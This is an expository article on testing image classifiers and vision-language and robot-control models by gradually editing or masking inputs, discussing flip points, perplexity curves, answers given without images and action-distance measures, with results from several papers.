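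The fur scores alone would have hidden the difference between the networks, since the unbiased network's score is only about 10% lower than the others. The average slope measures how far the output moves, while a flip depends on whether it crosses 0.5. Four invented curves, each with 91 steps, show how loosely these are connected:

| Probability of "cat" | Total movement | Average change per step | Flip |
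|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.0011 | Yes |
| Rises from 0.02 to 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.0051 | No |
| Rises from 0.02 to 0.47, then returns to 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0099 | No |
| Rises from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.0110 | Yes |

The last two rows match the published scores. The unbiased network's score of 0.0099 over 92 images means its output moved by about 0.9 in total. A probability that stays below 0.5 can't rise that far, so the output must have gone both up and down, provided the score uses the same probability as the plots. Penzel and Denzler mention only that the network's score for "cat" increased.

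This near-tie was not typical. Lightening the fur of all the dark cats in the test set gave average scores of 0.0015 for the unbiased network, 0.0047 for the one trained on dark cats and 0.0031 for the one trained on dark dogs.

They also tested how well the score predicts whether an edit changes a network's output. With the best possible threshold, it was right for 84% and 82% of the photographs on the two biased networks. The best of six attribution methods, which compared maps made before and after the edit, reached 68% and 67%. But the comparison favours the score, because calculating it requires the network's outputs for all the edited images, and those outputs already show whether the prediction changed. If the task was to predict flips, 84% accuracy means the average slope was wrong for about one photograph in six.

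### Coloured patches, grey hair and turning toys

Some properties can be changed without an editing model. In one collection of skin photographs, many pictures of harmless moles contain large coloured patches that researchers placed next to the moles. A network trained on this collection may learn that a patch means "harmless". Penzel and Denzler blended patches into ten pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and raised the patches' opacity from 0 to 1. They used five different patches for each picture.

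Training on pictures with patches raised the score for all four network designs, from 0.00061 to 0.00531 for ResNet18 and from 0.00016 to 0.00208 for a vision transformer. The average output of the three biased convolutional networks crossed from "melanoma" to "harmless", but the transformer's did not. Since these curves are averages, they don't show how many individual melanomas the networks would have missed. A grey patch of the same shape would have been a useful control, because a coloured patch also hides skin and adds edges.

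The next experiment followed a property through training. Eight network designs learned to label faces as young or old, in a collection where grey hair is more common among the old. Penzel and Denzler tested each network before training and after each of 100 rounds, by gradually turning one young person's hair grey. They trained each design once from random starting values and once from a network that had already learned ImageNet. These results from the 2025 version show that a larger average slope doesn't always mean more flips:

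| Network and starting point | Average score | Flips in 101 tests | Significant effects in 101 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, ImageNet | 0.0319 | 86 | 101 |
| DenseNet121, random | 0.0033 | 5 | 101 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.0178 | 54 | 101 |
| ViT-B/16, random | 0.0085 | 55 | 101 |
| ConvMixer, ImageNet | 0.0145 | 32 | 101 |
| ConvMixer, random | 0.0114 | 49 | 100 |
| ConvNeXt-S, random | 0.0024 | 1 | 101 |

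The two vision transformers (ViT-B/16) flipped about equally often, although one had twice the average slope of the other. The ConvMixer with the higher slope flipped less often. The ConvNeXt-S flipped only once, yet all of its effects were significant, which supports the suspicion that the permutation test is easy to pass.

Comparing the networks' accuracy would not have revealed these differences. The two DenseNets finished at 85.8% and 84.2%, but grey hair changed one's decision in 86 tests and the other's in five. Their scores also rose and fell sharply between rounds, even late in training, so a curve for one saved copy of a network may not describe a copy saved a few rounds later.

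When the researchers greyed the hair of a second young person, hardly any network responded. They suspect that other features linked to the "young" label, such as visible makeup, mattered more for that face. One photograph therefore can't show how a network treats hair colour in general.

The last experiment used photographs of a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus, each taken through a full rotation on a turntable. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scored how well the pictures matched descriptions such as "toy elephant". The stegosaurus matched its descriptions best from the side and worst from the front or back. The main paper presents this as the general pattern, but in the 2025 version the elephant and giraffe matched best shortly after half a turn.

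CLIP identified the right toy throughout, so these curves have no flip point. They do show why comparing only the first and last pictures can be misleading. After a full turn, the toy looks the same as at the start, so the difference in match is close to zero even if the match changed a great deal in between.

### Unequal steps

Opacity and rotation have natural units, but guidance scale doesn't. Raising it from 3 to 4 may darken a dog's fur much more than raising it from 10 to 11. Penzel and Denzler found that the scale at which an edit took effect and the scale at which the prediction flipped both varied between photographs, even with the same instruction and settings.

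Their editor also has a second scale, which controls how closely the result must resemble the original. Varying it between 1 and 3 mainly changed where the prediction flipped. A flip at a guidance scale of 5 therefore reflects the editor and its settings as much as the classifier. A more informative horizontal axis would be the property itself, measured in each edited image, for instance as the average brightness of the fur.

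Age and hairstyle are harder to measure, but an experimenter can still check whether the images are evenly spaced. Parihar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Kontinuous Kontext*, did this when they collected training data for an editor with an explicit strength setting. They measured the visual distance between each pair of neighbouring images and rejected series in which the distances were too uneven. If qᵢ is the share of the total distance covered by step i, and there are N steps, the unevenness can be written as

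q₁ ln(Nq₁) + q₂ ln(Nq₂) + … + q_N ln(Nq_N)

This measure is 0 when all the steps are equal. If one of six steps covers 75% of the distance and the others cover 5% each, it is 0.83. If the model's decision flips at that large step, the flip may look abrupt only because the picture changed abruptly. Checks on this measure and other aspects of quality reduced the collection from 110,000 series to 64,000, so uneven or faulty series seem to be common. Visual distance counts every change in the picture, so even spacing doesn't guarantee equal steps in the named property.

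Newer editing methods aim for smoother control. Endo, Hao and Sumi (2026) warn in *FlowSlider* that changing the guidance scale can make an edit weaken again at higher settings, drift towards a different change or damage the rest of the picture. Their method splits each update into a part that carries out the edit and a part that keeps the picture close to the original, then strengthens only the editing part. This should give a better horizontal axis, but they tested the method for editing pictures, not for finding where a classifier's decision flips.

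### Unintended changes

An editor that turns hair grey might also add wrinkles. If an age classifier then changes its answer, the curve seems to show that the classifier relies on hair colour, but it may be responding to the wrinkles. Using inpainting to fill occluded regions raises a similar problem.

Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, measured such side effects. Their editor receives three labels for each face: smiling, male and young. They changed only the smile label, then used separate classifiers to measure how clearly each attribute showed in the results. In the table, 50 would be chance and 100 perfect separation. The last column is the average pixel error after reversing the edit:

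| Guidance scale | Smiling | Male | Young | Reversal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for all labels | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 | 0.113 |
| 2 for all labels | 97.7 | 99.6 | 88.3 | 0.203 |
| 3 for all labels | 98.8 | 99.9 | 90.3 | 0.263 |
| 3 for smiling, 1.2 for the others | 99.6 | 95.4 | 77.6 | 0.177 |

Between scales 2 and 3, the smile score rose by only 1.1 points, partly because it was already close to its maximum, while the age score rose by 2.0. A classifier whose decision changed in that range might be responding to age. Giving each label its own scale, as in the last row, largely prevented the side effects.

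An editor that receives only a written instruction has no separate age label to strengthen, so the problem may take a different form, but it doesn't disappear. When Penzel and Denzler asked their editor to change only the background, it sometimes changed the animal and left the background almost unchanged. In another case, it changed the background correctly but replaced the animal. High guidance scales also produced artefacts in the grey-hair series, so Penzel and Denzler stopped that series at a scale of 9.75.

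Further background tests replaced the editor with a simple program that darkened or brightened pixels near the edges of the picture. The unbiased network still labelled some dogs as cats at the strongest settings, perhaps because the program had also altered the animals.

To catch such changes, the experimenter can look through the whole series, run separate classifiers for properties that should stay constant, and reverse the edit to see whether the original comes back. If the property belongs to one region, such as the hair, pasting only that region from the edited image into the original removes changes elsewhere. Comparing networks with opposite biases on the same images is also very informative, as the fur experiment showed, but it requires training those networks.

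### Effects that reverse

Penzel and Denzler imagine a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey and then to white. An age classifier might predict "old" for grey hair but return to "young" for white hair, because some young people bleach their hair. An experimenter who compared only brown with white would conclude that hair colour has no effect.

Suppose the probability of "young" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and then returns to 0.9. The difference between the ends is 0, but the total movement is 1.2. The property gradient detects this movement because it adds up the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a curve that reverses from one that moves equally far in a single direction. Bisection wouldn't find the two flips, because the decision is the same at both ends.

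A simple check is to divide the absolute difference between the first and last outputs by the total movement along the curve. The ratio is 1 if the output moves in only one direction and 0 if it returns to where it started. A low ratio is a reason to examine the whole curve and the edited images, since the editor may have caused the reversal. If the hair turns grey and then partly brown again at higher scales, even a classifier that relies on hair colour in a simple way will produce a curve that reverses.

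### Progressive exaggeration and newer counterfactuals

An older method, from *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019), works in the opposite direction. It trains a generator to change a picture until a classifier's output has moved by a chosen amount. With steps of 0.1, the generator tries to produce versions of a face that the classifier rates as smiling with probability 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. A plot of the output against the step is a straight line by design, so it can't reveal a flip point, but the pictures show what changes from one step to the next.

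For a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, the heart grew in the generated images as the predicted probability rose. This matches the definition of the disease, although the generator had no explicit information about heart size.

Singla and colleagues also trained a smile classifier on data in which every smiling face was male. When the generator removed the smile, the person's apparent gender changed in 35% of the images, compared with 8% for an unbiased classifier. Such a change would contaminate a test of a named property, but here it reveals the bias even if the experimenter didn't suspect it. However, the gradual series made the bias hard to notice, and people shown images for the biased classifier chose "smile and gender" only 12.5% of the time.

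The method needs the classifier's gradients and a generator trained for that classifier, while Penzel and Denzler need only its outputs and an existing editor. But Penzel and Denzler can test only properties they think to name. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) takes a more global approach. It uses a diffusion model to add or remove many named attributes and records how the classifier's score changes.

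*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) varies the strength of an edit and plots the flip rate (the share of images whose classification changes) against the damage to the images. At any given flip rate, its method changed the images less than an older method did. As the older method's flip rate approached 100%, its image quality collapsed and some of the smiles it produced had glowing teeth, so flips obtained that way are weak evidence that the classifier relies on smiles.

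## Masking images for models that write text or control robots

Most of the models covered so far pick one class from a fixed list. A vision-language model writes an answer to a question about a picture, and a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Experimenters can still hide parts of the picture, but they need a different target score.

### Scoring a written answer

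A vision-language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the picture, the question and the tokens so far. Many studies fix one answer, either the correct one or the model's own answer to the intact picture, and track its probability as more of the picture is removed. If the model wrote a new answer at each level of removal, the answers would differ in length and wording and be hard to compare.

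The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers always look improbable. Perplexity corrects for length:

PPL = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T)

Here T is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_T are their probabilities. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 4 means the geometric mean of the token probabilities was 1/4. The curve therefore rises as masking removes evidence.

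Averaging over tokens can hide a large change, because many tokens hardly depend on the picture. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 who had painted a picture, and it named Leonardo da Vinci. When the painting was completely blurred, it named Vincent van Gogh. Yet most tokens of the original answer kept nearly the same probability, including "was", "by" and the later pieces of Leonardo's name, which are predictable from the first. If one token in a ten-token answer falls from a probability of 0.9 to 0.001 and the others don't change, the perplexity only about doubles.

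Xing and colleagues therefore score only the tokens whose log-probability falls most when they blur the whole picture. They also leave out the first token, which largely sets the sentence structure. This changed the deletion and insertion scores of their heatmaps only slightly, but it makes a single curve easier to interpret.

Fixing the answer also gives the model a hint, because the model receives the answer's earlier tokens along with the damaged picture. *Seeing It or Not?* (2025) plotted deletion and insertion curves for single tokens in eight examples and found no consistent trend, which it attributed mainly to the preceding tokens.

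Perplexity doesn't show when the model would give a different answer, and with free text it can be unclear what counts as different. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that, once part of the picture is missing, describes a coucal as "a bird", which is vaguer but still correct.

Yes/no questions avoid this problem. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, asked models whether a picture showed a particular plant, animal, person or other entity. They counted a picture as recognised only if the model said yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones, which would happen by chance one time in 16. They then damaged recognised pictures step by step with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution, and kept the first version the model failed to recognise. This gives a flip point for a model that writes text,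 although stopping at the first failure would miss any later recovery.

### Answers that don't need the picture

A vision-language model's accuracy curve may never fall to chance, because the model can often answer from the question alone. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, which has five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 was right 61.5% of the time with the images and 43.8% without them. An accuracy curve for this test might fall by only about 18 percentage points and level off well above the 20% expected from guessing.

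The wording of the questions and answer options can contain many clues to the correct answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it did better than the leading image models and the average radiologist.

The end of the curve also depends on how the image is removed and whether the prompt mentions its absence. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt acknowledged that there was no image and asked for a guess. A fully grey image might produce a different result, since the model may not treat it as missing.

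One solution is to discard questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models answered correctly without it, which left only about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. The number removed probably overstates how many questions have textual clues, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions. The filter also makes scores on the remaining questions hard to interpret. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, which is below chance. Asadi and colleagues recommend using such scores only to compare the models used for the filtering.

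For an occlusion curve, it is simpler to keep all the questions and draw the no-image score as a horizontal line. The gap between that line and the score with intact images is the most the picture can contribute on average. For single questions, the drop in the answer's probability is more informative. When Xing and colleagues blurred the pictures completely, LLaVA-1.5's answer lost less than 30% of its probability on a quarter of the questions in one benchmark, while the same was true of another model, Cambrian, on only 3% of them.

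An answer that stays the same without the picture doesn't prove that the model ignored the picture when it was there, because the picture and the question might each be enough for the answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which looks for signs of these unchanged answers inside the model, treats comparing answers with and without the picture as only an indirect measure.

### The perplexity information curve

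DEX-AR is an attribution method for models that write text. For each token, it maps how the token's logit depends on the model's attention to each image patch. It gives more weight to attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention, that respond more to the picture than to the text. It then combines the maps for all tokens, giving more weight to tokens that depend on the picture. In one description of a cluttered scene, the map for "suit" highlights a pile of suitcases, while the map for "case", the rest of the word, is almost empty.

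In their main test, Bousselham and colleagues replaced up to 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, starting with the highest-ranked. They divided the perplexity of the correct answer by its perplexity for the intact picture and calculated the area under the resulting curve. If hiding pixels has no effect, the ratio stays at 1 and the area is 0.9.

On VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs, DEX-AR's area for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.93. Hiding most of the picture therefore hardly changed the perplexity of the correct answer on average. The other seven methods scored between 0.88 and 0.93, so this test could barely distinguish good maps from bad ones. If a model can answer from the question alone, even a perfect map will produce a flat curve.

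The effect was much larger on ImageNet, where DEX-AR's area for another model, BakLLaVA, was 18.1. But this number depends on the formula, and the paper gives two versions. The appendix divides one perplexity by the other, while the main text first raises *e* to the power of each. If the perplexity rises from 2 to 4, the appendix's formula gives 2 and the main text's gives 7.4.

The perplexity information curve is an insertion curve that starts from the mean colour, but its horizontal axis is file size. At each step, the experimenter saves the partly restored picture in the compressed WebP format and records its file size and the perplexity of the correct answer. The experimenter rescales both values before plotting them.

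If H is the file size, the rescaled values after restoring a fraction *p* of the pixels are

H_norm(p) = (H(p) − H(hidden)) / (H(original) − H(hidden))

PPL_norm(p) = (PPL(p) − PPL(hidden)) / (PPL(original) − PPL(hidden))

The rescaled perplexity and rescaled file size are both 0 for the fully hidden picture and 1 for the original. For example, if restoring some pixels lowers the perplexity from 12 to 4, and the original's perplexity is 2, the rescaled perplexity is (4 − 12) / (2 − 12) = 0.8. If the file has regained a fifth of its lost size, the model has recovered 80% of the perplexity difference with 20% of the lost information. A larger area under the curve of rescaled perplexity against rescaled file size means that the map ranks useful regions earlier.

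File size is often a better measure of information than pixel count, because a patch of plain sky compresses to almost nothing and a face doesn't. But it measures visual detail, whether or not the detail helps to answer the question. The edges of the restored regions also take up space, which penalises scattered pixels. This may explain why the two tests rank some methods so differently for BakLLaVA on ImageNet:

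| Map | Area when removing pixels | Area under information curve |
|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 18.10 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.50 | 0.44 |
| Attention × gradient | 12.60 | 0.65 |
| RISE | 6.39 | 0.65 |
| Attention rollout | 6.13 | 0.69 |

Of eight methods, DEX-AR did best on both removal and the information curve. Integrated gradients, which tends to highlight scattered pixels, came second on removal and last on the information curve. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, did the reverse.

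The rescaled perplexity can also make a gradual recovery look abrupt. Suppose the perplexity is 1,000 for the hidden picture and 2 for the original. When it falls to 50, the rescaled value is 0.95, although the average token has a probability of 1/50. Rescaling the logarithm of the perplexity instead would give 0.48. Bousselham and colleagues report areas rather than curves, so readers can't tell from their results where or how suddenly the models recovered.

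### Masking words and image patches together

Masking both inputs can reveal this kind of redundancy. Suppose a model answers "yellow" to "What colour is this ripe banana?" and an experimenter hides the picture, the words "ripe banana", or both:

| Picture | "Ripe banana" | Probability of "yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.95 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.90 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.92 |
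| Hidden | Hidden | 0.20 |

Hiding the picture lowers the probability by 0.05 with the words present and by 0.72 without them. The interaction is 0.95 − 0.90 − 0.92 + 0.20 = −0.67, which is negative because the inputs can substitute for each other. A positive interaction would mean that the two inputs together raise the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, measure such interactions for CLIP and similar models, which score how well a caption matches a picture. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random combinations of image patches and caption tokens, then fits this formula to the scores:

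score ≈ e₀ + the sum of eᵢ over visible tokens + the sum of eᵢⱼ over visible pairs

Image patches count as tokens here. eᵢ is the separate contribution of token i, and eᵢⱼ is the interaction between tokens i and j. Each token stays visible with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.7, most of the input usually remains, so it is closer to what the model saw in training. This setting worked better for the first half of a deletion curve, while *p* = 0.3 worked better for the second half.

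CLIP processes the picture and the caption separately before comparing them, so joint masking takes much less computation. For example, 1,000 masked pictures and 1,000 masked captions give a million scores, but the model has to process only 2,000 inputs.

In one example, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and a patch of the picture containing the printed word "dollar", which shows that the model was partly matching spelling. Masking only the picture could show that this patch mattered, but not that its effect depended on "doll".

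Baniecki and colleagues also combined four photographs into one picture and named up to four of the objects in the caption. They measured how much of each explanation linked the words to the right photographs, where a random explanation would score 0.25. Grad-ECLIP, which gives each token a single value, scored 0.68 with one named object and 0.28 with four. FIxLIP with *p* = 0.7 scored 0.83 and 0.85. The test partly guarantees this result, because a single value per token can't show which word belongs to which photograph, but ordinary heatmaps do have this limitation when a caption names several objects.

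### What models say they relied on

Asking a model which input it used would be much cheaper than masking. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested whether such statements match the model's behaviour. They gave ten models one of two inputs and asked for an answer, as well as the answer the model would give if it had both. They then supplied both inputs and checked whether the answer changed. The table shows medians over the models and over which input was missing:

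| Task | Inputs | Predicted changes | Actual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | Plot summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow in a network | Text and diagram of the same network | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | Two sets of three camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Odd or even functions | Text and graph of the same function | 0% | 7.4% |

Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed.

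Some of the gap comes from how the researchers scored answers and worded the prompt. A film's genres had to match exactly, so adding one genre counted as a change. With a looser criterion, the median actual change on films fell to 62.9%. The prompt told models that repeating their answer was normal if the other input would add nothing. Removing this hint for two models raised their median predicted change on films from 10.3% to 32.0%, but actual changes still usually exceeded predictions. For the network and function tasks, predicting no change was reasonable because both inputs contained the same information. The answers changed anyway, probably because the models read one format better than the other.

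Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what they would have answered with each one alone. For films, the models' statements implied that neither input was enough in 14.3% of cases, but when the researchers removed the inputs, the true figure was 38.0%. For driving, the models erred in the other direction, claiming that either set of cameras would be enough in 41.3% of cases when the true figure was 59.3%.

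The models were poor at predicting how their answers would change without the evidence, but they were good at locating it. For the driving questions, human annotations show which cameras contain the evidence. When a model's statements singled out one set of cameras, it was the right set 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when the researchers inferred the set from the model's behaviour. The driving test had only 55 questions. The study also removed whole inputs, so it can't show whether models can predict how much of a picture they need.

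### Robot actions and action distance

A vision-language-action model outputs numbers that control the robot's movements, so there is no class probability to plot. Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, plot the distance between the actions the model plans with the intact images and with the masked ones:

d(k) = ‖a_masked(k) − a_intact‖

Here *k* is the fraction of image tokens masked, and the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two plans. The tested model, Evo-1, starts from random noise and refines it into a plan, a sequence of 50 actions. Both plans start from the same noise, since different noise could change the plan without any masking.

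GRAF-VLA ranks the image tokens by combining attention weights with gradients over all the refinement steps. To hide a token, Agrawal and colleagues removed the patch's content inside the network but kept its position. The robot followed the intact plan throughout this test, so its errors couldn't build up. These are the averages over 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a collection in which a robot arm moves household objects:

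| Top-ranked tokens masked or restored | Distance when masking | Distance when restoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6.49 |
| 20% | 3.50 | 3.37 |
| 40% | 5.36 | 1.72 |
| 60% | 6.21 | 1.06 |
| 80% | 6.74 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 6.49 | 0 |

Masking the top 60% moved the plan 6.21 units, or 96% of the distance it moved with everything masked. Masking 80% moved the plan further than masking everything did. Restoring the top 80% removed about 90% of the initial distance.

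The average curve changes gradually, and fastest at the start. But six widely spaced levels could miss a sudden change within the first 20%, and averaging could hide sudden changes in individual plans.

The way distances add up may also explain some of the curve's shape. If every masked token pushed the plan equally far in an unrelated direction, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of masked tokens. Masking a random 20% would then produce 45% of the full distance, close to the measured 54%. Restoring a random 20% would leave 89% of the distance, while restoring GRAF-VLA's top 20% left only 52%. This suggests that the ranking finds important tokens, although a measured curve for random tokens would be better evidence. AGVP, a simpler ranking based on attention alone, did slightly better than GRAF-VLA at most levels.

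### When a continuous action counts as changed

A robot's plan can change by any amount, so the experimenter has to decide how large a change matters. A fixed distance is a poor cut-off, because a deviation that is harmless while the arm crosses empty space can make it miss a cup it is reaching for. The same total deviation can also come from one large error or many small ones. A tolerance in physical units, such as how far the gripper can be from an object and still grasp it, would be more meaningful. Some parts of an action, such as opening or closing the gripper, may have a natural flip point.

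Task success provides another threshold. In a further test, Agrawal and colleagues let the robot act on the masked images, ranking and masking the tokens again each time it made a new plan. These are the success rates on LIBERO:

| Tokens masked | Random tokens | GRAF-VLA's top-ranked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.5% | 59.5% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 5.5% | 1.2% |

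The success rate falls much more steeply than the action distance rises. It is 85% with little masking and, by linear interpolation, drops below half of that when about 16% of tokens are masked if they are top-ranked, or 54% if they are random. This steep fall doesn't mean that any single plan changed abruptly, because small errors can build up as the robot acts on them, and each attempt counts only as a success or a failure.

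These curves follow a ranking of tokens, so they don't show which object the robot needs to see. *VLA-Trace* (2026) tests this more directly by masking the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background. It fills the masked region with black or a coarse mosaic, but its main results average over the two, which could hide a difference between them. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) instead blurs random parts of the camera image and builds a heatmap from the resulting action distances. Growing a mask over one named object and recording both the action distance and the success rate would show how much of that object the mask can cover before the robot fails.
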